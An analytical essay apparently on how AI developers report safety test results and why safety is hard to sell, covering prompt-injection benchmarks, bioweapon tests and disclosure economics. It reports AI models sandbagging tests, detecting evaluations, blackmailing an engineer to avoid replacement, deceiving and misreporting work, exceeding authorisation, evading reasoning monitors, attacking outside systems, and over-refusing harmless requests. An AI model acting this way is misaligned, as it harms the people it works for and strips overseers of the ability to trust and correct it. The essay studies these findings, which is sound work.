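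Another of the card's tests, which measures how well a model resists known prompt injection attacks hidden in connected apps, looks ready for replacement. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.561, and the three models since then have scored 0.992, 0.990 and 0.992. In the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.5, a more powerful model in the same family, in 20.8% of cases within 15 attempts. The models and attacks differ, but someone who read only the OpenAI card might think prompt injection was nearly solved.

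The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The next model can't improve on a 0% attack success rate, and a rival could at best tie. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Developers that want to find faults in their models have to keep replacing their safety tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that it tries to move beyond any test on which models perform perfectly. Ability benchmarks become too easy just as fast, but their replacements are often public tests that several developers use. When a developer replaces a private safety test, its rivals have no scores on the new one.

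### Secret questions and the STREAM standard

Some tests have to stay private. To check whether GPT-5.5 Instant could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also used a set it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific about practical knowledge that people normally get only by doing the work. Publishing such questions with their answers could help an attacker with the steps that are hardest to learn.

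Readers depend on the developer's description of the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmarks, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and elsewhere. Developers would report, for example, how many questions the test had, who graded the answers, which safeguards were on, how human experts did and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. The standard has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

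Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the list to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of the reports partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. None met the other seven. No single test came close to the combined total:

| Report | Most criteria at least partly met by any one test |
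|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of the 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report gave a sample question, full details of how testers drew out the model's ability, or a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusion. In discussing Anthropic's November 2026 card, Mowshowitz repeated the last complaint, so at least that gap has persisted.

The three researchers had all helped write the standard, which did not exist when the reports came out. Scoring required judgement calls, though two of the researchers scored most tests independently, and the team sent the results to the companies for comment. The team chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. Model cards may have improved since spring 2025.

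Reed and colleagues' most useful finding for comparing models is that results can depend on which version of a test a company runs. All three companies used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI ran an early version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On a harder version that SecureBio later recommended, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Two versions with the same name therefore gave different results, one showing no progress in a dangerous ability and the other a clear gain. Google left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests.

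### Models that recognise a test

A safety score is less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI (2025) gave o3 a scenario in which a high score on a benchmark would lead to the removal of some of its abilities, and told it that this was a test. o3's written reasoning included a plan to get exactly half the answers right and marked individual questions "purposely wrong".

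That is one example from an artificial scenario, and the prompt disclosed the test. It shows how a model may behave when told it is being tested, but not how often models detect tests on their own. Anthropic later found that the Mythos 5.2 generation expresses suspicion of a test more often than the company's other recent models, which suggests that such detection is becoming more common. The effect probably varies in size between models, which makes it hard to compare scores across companies. If one model detects most tests and another detects few, the first may look safer for that reason alone, and no one yet knows how to correct for this.

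### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both also ran the tests on their own models, and both relaxed the outer filters on their APIs to allow the tests.

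OpenAI's tests of its own models and Anthropic's gave mixed results. All the Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of whether users can trick a model into revealing a password. In 13 scenarios that tempted models to deceive, each run 100 times, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions about facts and people when they had no web access. OpenAI's models answered far more of these questions, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether refusing more often makes Claude safer depends on how much a user minds a wrong answer compared with no answer.

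In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had one Claude model hold long simulated conversations with each model being tested and another score them. They found o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with clearly harmful requests. o3 also refused harmless requests more often than the others, in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. A second automatic tester, which chose its own lines of attack, did not find o3 better than the Claude models. The ranking therefore depended on the method, even though the same company ran both tests.

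The exercise is the best evidence that rivals can test each other, and the results look credible partly because each company published some that favoured the other. But both warned against precise comparisons, for reasons that were visible in the data:

- OpenAI had developed many of its attacks against its own models and then replayed them on Claude, which may have had other weaknesses.
- Anthropic used a text format for software tools that it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations.
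- On StrongREJECT, the jailbreak test, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

One of those grading mistakes involved a landlord who wanted to keep out families and disabled tenants without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful screening criteria and reminded him to apply them equally, but the grader marked its answer as a successful jailbreak.

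The results also came too late to help most buyers, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time it published them and was already replacing the models they covered. It isn't clear whether the two companies have repeated the joint tests. Bowman and colleagues announced no second round and expected such work to stay a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and each side knows its own models best. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. OpenAI did run one of its own alignment tests on three Claude models for the Astra launch in 2026, but it was also selling one of the models being compared.

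### What developers could change

Several of these obstacles are reporting habits that a developer could change without a rival's cooperation and without revealing anything dangerous. It could print the number of attempts beside every attack success rate, say which safeguards were on, and report how accurate its judge was on each model. Reed and colleagues found that the three companies could improve a good deal by copying each other's best practices, since Google gave error ranges for the virology test and the other two gave human scores. Running a shared test across companies is harder, but Gray Swan has done it.

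If developers published the private tests, outsiders could check the questions but models could memorise them, as with ability benchmarks. Questions about biological weapons are themselves a hazard, so the realistic aim is for a trusted reader to check them without publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for independent auditors with secure access to information that developers don't publish. They point out that companies already share confidential material with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories. Developers can currently influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

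Auditors couldn't settle what counts as harm, and the models might still notice that they were being tested. Safety scores would also go out of date, because attackers read about each new defence and look for a way round it, whereas a mathematics problem stays equally hard. An attack success rate measures a model against the attacks known on a certain date, so a buyer who reads it six months later has a weaker guarantee than the number suggests.

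## What a developer gains and loses by advertising safety

A developer could fix all of these reporting habits, beat its rivals on a fair safety test and still not increase its sales. Much of the harm a model can do falls on people who didn't buy it, and buyers can seldom tell whether a safety claim is true. A developer that publishes safety results can also lose its place on a leaderboard or a week of good press.

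### Who bears the harm

A buyer will pay for safety only in proportion to the harm it would bear itself. The figures in the following example are invented. Over a year, an ordinary model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and a safer model has a 1% chance. The expected harm is $200,000 for the ordinary model and $100,000 for the safer one, so the safer model avoids $100,000 of expected harm a year. For any customer,

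$$\text{most it should pay extra} = \text{its share of the harm} \times \text{expected harm avoided}$$

If a safer model would prevent $100,000 of harm, a bank that had to compensate everyone affected would pay up to $100,000 more for it. A small shop whose chatbot leaks shoppers' details might bear only 2% of the harm, because few shoppers would trace the leak to the shop, so it would pay at most $2,000 more. The other $98,000 of harm would fall on people who had no say in the purchase, and economists call this harm external. If the developer charged $5,000 more for the safer model, the shop would choose the ordinary one, although the extra $5,000 would prevent $100,000 of harm.

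Ability is easier to sell than safety because the buyer keeps most of the benefit. If an ordinary model saved a shop $3,000 a year more in staff time than a safer model at the same price, the ordinary model would be the better buy for the shop.

The example assumes that customers value avoiding a rare disaster at its expected cost. A firm that one accident would ruin may pay more than that to avoid it. But a bankrupt firm doesn't pay all of the damages, which gives it less reason to spend money on preventing the accident.

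Some of the best-known accidents of 2026 harmed outsiders rather than the models' users. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that work through many steps on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A ChatGPT or Claude subscriber therefore had no direct loss to avoid by switching to a safer model.

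Other failures hurt the customer. If someone hides instructions in an email and tricks a model into sending out a firm's files, the firm bears most of the loss. The safety result in OpenAI's announcement of Astra for businesses was about failures like these, namely exposing confidential information and deleting data.

### A benefit that buyers can't see

Customers who do bear the harm still have to work out which model is safer. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them from goods they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of the first kind and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Its typical example was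 repairs, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part.

Anyone can look up an AI model's price, and a programmer can get a fair idea of its coding ability in an afternoon. Safety is harder to judge because serious accidents are rare. If about 90% of an ordinary model's customers saw no accident in five years, compared with 95% of a safer model's customers, most customers in both groups would have the same experience and could reasonably believe that they had chosen a safe model.

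Even an accident wouldn't settle whether a model is safe. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), a review of research on how sellers reveal quality, Dranove and Jin point out that a hospital patient often can't tell whether the staff caused a bad outcome. Similarly, a firm whose files leak might not know whether to blame the model, the software around it or an employee's settings.

Customers quickly notice the drawbacks of safety measures, because they see when a model refuses a request or a monitoring system stops their work. OpenAI warned in the Astra launch post that its extra checks could sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks. Buyers have to take most of the benefit on trust, which lowers what they will pay for it. If the shop in the example thinks there is only a one in four chance that the developer's claim is true, the $2,000 it would pay falls to $500.

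A brand can make up for some of what buyers don't know. Dranove and Jin count branding and experience among the most common ways of assuring quality, though they think buyers may trust a third party's results more. But a brand covers everything a company does, so a customer who trusts Anthropic or OpenAI in general won't necessarily pay more for a better score on a particular safety test.

### Why silence should look like a bad score

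According to a classic argument, sellers will disclose their products' quality even when nobody requires them to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, published versions of it.

Suppose three firms have models that score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test. Buyers know the three scores but not which firm has which, and they pay more for a higher score. If no firm publishes, buyers treat every model as a 60, the average. The firm with the 90 can charge more if it publishes, so it does. Buyers now know that the other two firms have 60 and 30, and they treat each as a 45. The firm with the 60 therefore gains by publishing too. Buyers then know that the last firm's score is 30, so it gains nothing by hiding it. Economists call this process unraveling.

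Milgrom modeled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them or be vague, but can't lie. In equilibrium the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst that is consistent with what the salesman said. If the salesman says that the product meets or exceeds a standard, the buyer concludes that it only just meets it. The salesman's best response is to tell the buyer everything relevant.

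OpenAI claimed that Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol but gave no rates. A buyer of this kind would have learned little from the claim and would have assumed the smallest improvement that fits the words.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a product's results are 95, 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and the buyer has time for three, the salesman mentions 95, 90 and 80. The buyer correctly infers that the others are 80 or lower but can't tell that one is 20. A launch post is much like this, since the developer has room for only a few headline scores. But the results in Milgrom's model all measure the same quality, and a buyer who sees three good mathematics scores can't conclude much about a model's resistance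 to prompt injection.

### Where the argument fails for AI models

Developers don't disclose everything, so at least one of the argument's conditions must fail. The main conditions are that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers can verify the scores, care about the quality being measured, and notice when a score is missing.

Safety scores are hard to verify because developers run most of their safety tests in private. Milgrom acknowledges that his argument requires more than true scores, since the buyer must in effect be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that for a safety test. A developer might have run five tests and published only the two that went well.

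The argument also holds only if sellers know the quality of their own products. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI had disclosed its own, so for a while it could have said in good faith that it had nothing to report. Outsiders can also judge a model differently from its developer. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, but the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests were different, so the two claims don't flatly contradict each other, but a customer would struggle to combine them.

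Firms with good scores have a reason to publish them so that buyers don't take them for worse firms, but disclosure costs can stop this unraveling partway. Suppose three firms score 90, 60 and 30, and publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 20 points in lost sales or bad press. If none of them publishes, buyers treat each as a 60. The top firm still publishes, because 70 is better than 60. Buyers then treat the other two as 45. The middle firm would be left with 40 if it published, so it stays silent and buyers take it for slightly below average. Dranove and Jin see something like this among hospitals, where highly ranked ones advertise their rankings and average ones don't.

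The expense of running a test matters less to an AI developer than the consequences of publishing the result. One worry is setting a precedent. Dranove and Jin cite work by Grubb on sellers who withhold a good result because buyers would then expect to see the next one, which could be worse. OpenAI took this risk when it opened the Astra launch with a claim about alignment, and the next version of Astra did worse on some alignment tests.

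The evidence on whether buyers notice missing safety documentation is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro topped Chatbot Arena before it had a model card, and programmers used GPT-4.1 heavily although it never had one. Neither case shows that buyers noticed the gap and accepted it, and most had probably never opened a system card. People who write about AI pay more attention. After Meta released Llama 4 without a safety report, commentators questioned whether the company was reluctant to disclose risks, according to the Chinese technology site LeiTech.

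Health care is a discouraging precedent. Patients bear the harm of bad care themselves, yet Dranove and Jin report that most consumers don't know hospital report cards exist. They add that newspaper stories seem to help, and suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average. Restaurants usually didn't show their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to. In 1998 the industry's national association fought a rule requiring every restaurant in Los Angeles County to display its hygiene grade. If customers had already assumed that an undisclosed grade was a bad one, only the dirtiest restaurants would have had anything to lose from the rule.

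### What people say about safety and what they pay

Surveys suggest that the public cares about AI safety. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, about 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while about 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published the same year, about 70% thought AI needed regulation.

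But the Gallup question is about rules for everyone, and people could answer it without paying anything. Someone can sensibly want every developer to follow safety rules and still refuse to pay extra for the safest chatbot, because a single purchase would hardly change the overall risk from AI. The invented example implies the same for external harm. The Gallup result is therefore better evidence of support for regulation than of demand for safer products.

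People in the Melbourne survey also acted less cautiously than their opinions suggested. Two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. About two thirds of the employees who used AI at work admitted relying on its answers without checking them. The risk fell partly on them, and checking would have taken only time.

Business customers worry most visibly about harms to themselves. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies, nearly a third of respondents reported bad consequences from inaccurate AI output, more than from any other risk. Accuracy is closely tied to ability, however, so a developer can advertise a lower error rate as a sign of a smarter model.

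None of these surveys shows what anyone pays for safety. Demirer and colleagues estimated how much prices rise with a model's score on an ability index. There seems to be no similar estimate for safety, and one would be hard to produce while so few rival models have scores on the same safety test. Even with those scores, economists would have to separate the effect of safety on price from the effect of brand. Buyers who pay more for Claude may think it is safer, or they may like how it writes code.

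### When refusals count as wrong answers

Safeguards can lower a model's ability scores, depending on how testers treat refusals. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is the clearest case. Anthropic ran every prompt through classifiers, programs that flag risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The API, which most testers used, returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on the same fallback.

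*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects what happened on independent tests. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, published its scores both ways:

| Vals AI's results for Claude Fable 5 | Refused prompts passed to Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
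| GPQA Diamond | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The overall score hardly moved because few of the tasks behind it set off the classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, the gap between the two scores amounts to about 75 of the 198 exam questions, which the model's safeguards blocked because they resembled something dangerous. Someone who looked only at the second column would think Anthropic's best public model was worse at science than 93 others.

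Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 more favorably by counting the fallback answers, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 came first with 64.9. That score accurately measures what a customer with the fallback gets, but part of it comes from Opus 4.8's answers.

On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long office-type jobs, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. On tasks that the safeguards diverted, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5, so the safeguards widened Fable 5's deficit from one point to two. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the testers put refusals at about 35% of tasks, which would give a combined rate nearer 21%.

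Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which was also a safety measure. ARC Prize wouldn't submit its secret test questions under that rule, so the model initially had no verified score on one of the tests that journalists follow most closely.

OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra's cybersecurity scores by running the model without its production safeguards. The 100% on ExploitBench is therefore the score of a model that ordinary customers can't use. The version on sale refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. OpenAI disclosed the test conditions in its post, but only in the cybersecurity section and not beside the headline figure. The public version would presumably have scored close to zero on a test of writing exploits if refusals had counted as failures.

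A government deciding how worried to be about a model needs its score without safeguards, while a customer needs its score with them. But a developer with strict safeguards does badly on a leaderboard that counts refusals as failures, and a rival with looser safeguards moves up without its model being any more capable. A developer can avoid most of the damage by persuading leaderboards to do as Artificial Analysis did and count a fallback model's answers.

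Customers can also punish safeguards directly. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic said it would weaken the model's help with building rival AI models, without telling the user, in a narrow set of cases that it expected to affect about 0.03% of queries. After an angry response, it changed the policy within 48 hours so that users would always see when a weaker model had taken over. Protecting its own lead was part of Anthropic's motive, which made the plan harder to defend as safety. Still, this small restriction, disclosed in a 319-page document, got far more attention than most of the safety results there.

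### The blackmail headlines

A safety finding that a developer reports openly can also become the main news about a model. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with a system card describing a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to company emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice but blackmail or accepting replacement, so the 84% figure does not measure how often this would happen in an office.

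The headlines mostly left that out. LeiTech quotes "AI learns to blackmail humans" and "Claude threatens to expose engineer's extramarital affair", and reports that Reuters and Fox Business were among the outlets covering the story almost at once. Some details in LeiTech's account are unreliable. It includes a company called Summit Bridge, an executive named Kyle and a rate of 96%, which seem to come from a separate study Anthropic published a month later.

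The first developer to publish a shared flaw takes most of the blame for it. In its second study, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers through similar scenarios, and models from OpenAI, Google and others also resorted to blackmail. But the public had already heard about the behavior as a story about Claude.

Dranove and Jin describe a related problem with cigarettes. No manufacturer wants to reveal the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand is less harmful than others, because the news would put people off cigarettes altogether. An AI developer whose model beats its rivals on a frightening test faces a milder version of this problem. Advertising that its model blackmails people less often would make the developer look better than its rivals, but it would also make AI models less appealing.

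Something similar happened to OpenAI in September 2026. It had found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. The Next Web's headline described Astra as a model that "sometimes tries to evade oversight". This is stronger than what the launch post says about those tests, since the model was following an instruction. The article did credit OpenAI for disclosing the problem in the launch material, but that probably did little to help sell the model.

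A developer can easily avoid such headlines by testing less. Dranove and Jin cite research on this effect under mandatory disclosure, where a drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects may run fewer studies of them. There is no direct evidence that AI developers have cut safety tests for this reason, though outsiders would have a hard time detecting such cuts. Anthropic went on publishing results of this kind after 2025.

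### A test result that stopped a sale

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

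The new model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. But Jain also described a trade-off, which Mint reports as a choice between making the model more persistent and making sure it didn't do unsafe or unauthorised things. A persistent model usually finishes more tasks, which raises scores on tests of long jobs. So the change that caused the safety problem could well have improved the model's headline scores, though OpenAI hasn't published any for it.

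OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time commercially. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. The delay was short, since it launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, although it isn't clear whether the new model came from the same base.

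OpenAI had already accepted a delay for GPT-6 Astra. In August it said it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in the unreleased model, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. Days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic had said its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay of a few weeks could matter.

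These cases show that a safety result can stop a launch, at least for a while, but not that OpenAI would have done the same without outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to block new models that lacked outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, so releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been very awkward.

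Outsiders also can't tell how large the problem was, because none of the three reports on GPT-6.1 gives a rate of deception or the level that OpenAI would have accepted. OpenAI gets the reputation for caution, but outsiders have no number to hold it to or to compare with the rates for GPT-6.2.

### Whether danger itself sells

Some critics, such as LeiTech, argue that publishing alarming safety results is a form of advertising, because the public reads danger as proof of ability. LeiTech cites the blackmail test, the rising risk ratings of OpenAI's models, and the 1,000 hours that OpenAI's testers spent labelling risky conversations about biology for o3 and o4-mini. It interprets the last figure as a message that the models are so advanced that they need this much guarding. It also observes, surely correctly, that a model blackmailing someone gets more attention than a ten-point gain on a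 benchmark.

LeiTech makes several mistakes besides mixing up the blackmail tests. It dates Llama 4 to June 2025 rather than April, and at one point attributes Adobe's image model Firefly to Google. Its main evidence is also ambiguous. Risk ratings have risen with each generation, but they would rise whether developers were exaggerating or honestly rating more capable models. The timing of safety reports is also weak evidence, since a report has to come out with the launch to be of any use to customers.

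The critics have a stronger case about the cyber scores. The Next Web calls leadership in cybersecurity "an awkward boast", because the same ability helps attackers. OpenAI could have warned people about Astra's hacking ability without putting its 100% on ExploitBench among the headline scores.

OpenAI responds that the ability is useful to defenders. In tests on recent flaws in Chrome, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. The public version can review code for weaknesses and help patch them. Through a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI planned to expand access and loosen the safeguards so that defenders could do more. It said in the launch post that the same skills also require stronger safeguards. This is a reasonable answer, and it also implies that the score is partly an advertisement, because security teams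 are customers and a model that finds more flaws is worth more to them.

The risk rating is harder to explain as marketing, because along with it OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported at the launch. Companies don't usually withhold the feature they are advertising. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's new safety monitoring also uses an extra 20% of computing power. OpenAI says that it now requires an alignment evaluation before it uses such models internally, where no customer would see the result.

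OpenAI still seems to have thought about publicity. In August it gave Axios the exclusive on Astra's possible Critical rating, published as *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The four weeks of stories about a model too dangerous to release quickly probably didn't hurt interest in it. OpenAI may have been sincerely concerned and also had a good press strategy, and the public record doesn't show how much each influenced its decisions.

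The little usage data available doesn't support the idea that danger raises sales. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, in the week of the blackmail headlines. In Demirer and colleagues' data from OpenRouter, users moved to Sonnet 4 from the previous Sonnet much as they had moved between earlier versions. The headlines didn't visibly drive customers away or attract many from rival companies. But OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers, who may have known that the blackmail test was artificial, and the test involved Opus rather than Sonnet. The effect on people who pay for a chatbot, or on investors, could have been quite different.

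## Safety results that developers have used to sell models

Evidence about a model's dangers may not help sell it, but some customers want a model that is less likely to harm their own work, and developers have begun to advertise that. They claim that their models are less likely to make false statements, follow instructions hidden in web pages and emails, or do more than the user authorised. Anthropic may also gain from a general reputation for caution. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and almost nobody has published evidence of their effect on sales.

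### False statements

When Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that the lowest hallucination score "could prove a significant selling point" with governments and institutions. The score came from AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that Artificial Analysis runs on models from many developers.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software, and each has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton (24.8). The model can't look anything up, and its instructions say that declining is better than answering wrongly. Another AI model then grades each answer. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model declines $a$ questions, its score is

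$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one adds, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong scores 0. If it declines 40 of the questions it would have got wrong, it scores 40.

Most ability tests reward guessing, and models did badly on this one, which deducts points for wrong answers. The best score at the launch in November 2025 was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. No model answered more questions correctly than GPT-5, which got 39% right, but it answered 81% of the rest wrongly, so its score works out at about -10. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

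The formula also explains how 54 could be the best score a year later. A model's score can't exceed the share of questions it gets right, and on the current version no model gets more than 68% right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right, so it must get about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones in every 100 questions, so it gets fewer right than Fable 5.1 but is much better at declining questions it would get wrong.

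Despite the headline in Tom's Hardware, the model with the lowest hallucination rate is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous model, at 4%. Carbon's rate is 11%. Franzen (2026) pointed out the increase in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to get right. Argon must have got fewer than half the questions right, or it would have been in the top three. Carbon leads because it knows a lot more than Argon, although it also guesses more.

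Google, however, reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests, according to Newsbricks' *Gemini 4 Carbon Launched With Advanced AI Cybersecurity*. Both results could be right, since a model can make things up less often in ordinary work and still guess more often at obscure facts. But buyers can use only the Artificial Analysis figures to compare Google's models with other companies'.

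The test is fairly hard to game. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. The gap would probably be larger if developers had trained their models on the public questions.

A good result on AA-Omniscience also helps a model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the general ranking that journalists quote. AA-Omniscience is one of the index's nine tests. According to Raschka, who analyses AI models on his own site, its accuracy score makes up 10% of the index and its non-hallucination rate 5%, so accuracy counts twice as much. A developer that reduces false answers can still move up the index, even if nobody reads its safety results.

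Nobody could have measured the effect on Carbon's sales in its first two weeks, because Google limited the model to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google made the model generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), the day after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

Anthropic has advertised resistance to prompt injection for longer than any other safety result discussed here. In November 2025, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry". Anthropic aimed the claim at customers who use Claude for critical tasks and want to know how it will cope with hackers. In the same section, Anthropic said it suspected that Opus 4.5 was the best-aligned frontier model from any developer. OpenAI made a similar claim for Astra ten months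 later.

Anthropic based its prompt injection claim on a Gray Swan test, and its chart included rival models. The table combines figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder with figures for two rivals that Willison copied from the chart.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
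| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

The chart supports the claim, but Opus 4.5's lead shrinks as the attacker makes more attempts. After one attempt, the rivals had failed about 2.7 times as often as Opus 4.5, and after a hundred, about 1.4 times as often. Willison titled his comment "Still susceptible to prompt injection". Anthropic agreed, writing in a separate article on its defences that prompt injection is "far from a solved problem".

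Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected this result to be the main attraction. Its launch post puts the result after the coding results, the price and 21 quotations from early customers. The customers praise the model's code, reasoning and low token use, and none of them mentions safety or attacks. The trade publication ITPro also emphasized coding, with the headline *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, and mentioned resistance to attacks in the line below.

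Anthropic claimed a record on another Gray Swan test in June 2026. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reports that attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 4.8% of cases within 100 attempts, compared with 6.1% for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. After a single attempt, the rate was 0.1% for all three models. Part of the drop from 63% in November may be due to a change in reporting, because Anthropic no longer reports attacks in which the user is the attacker.

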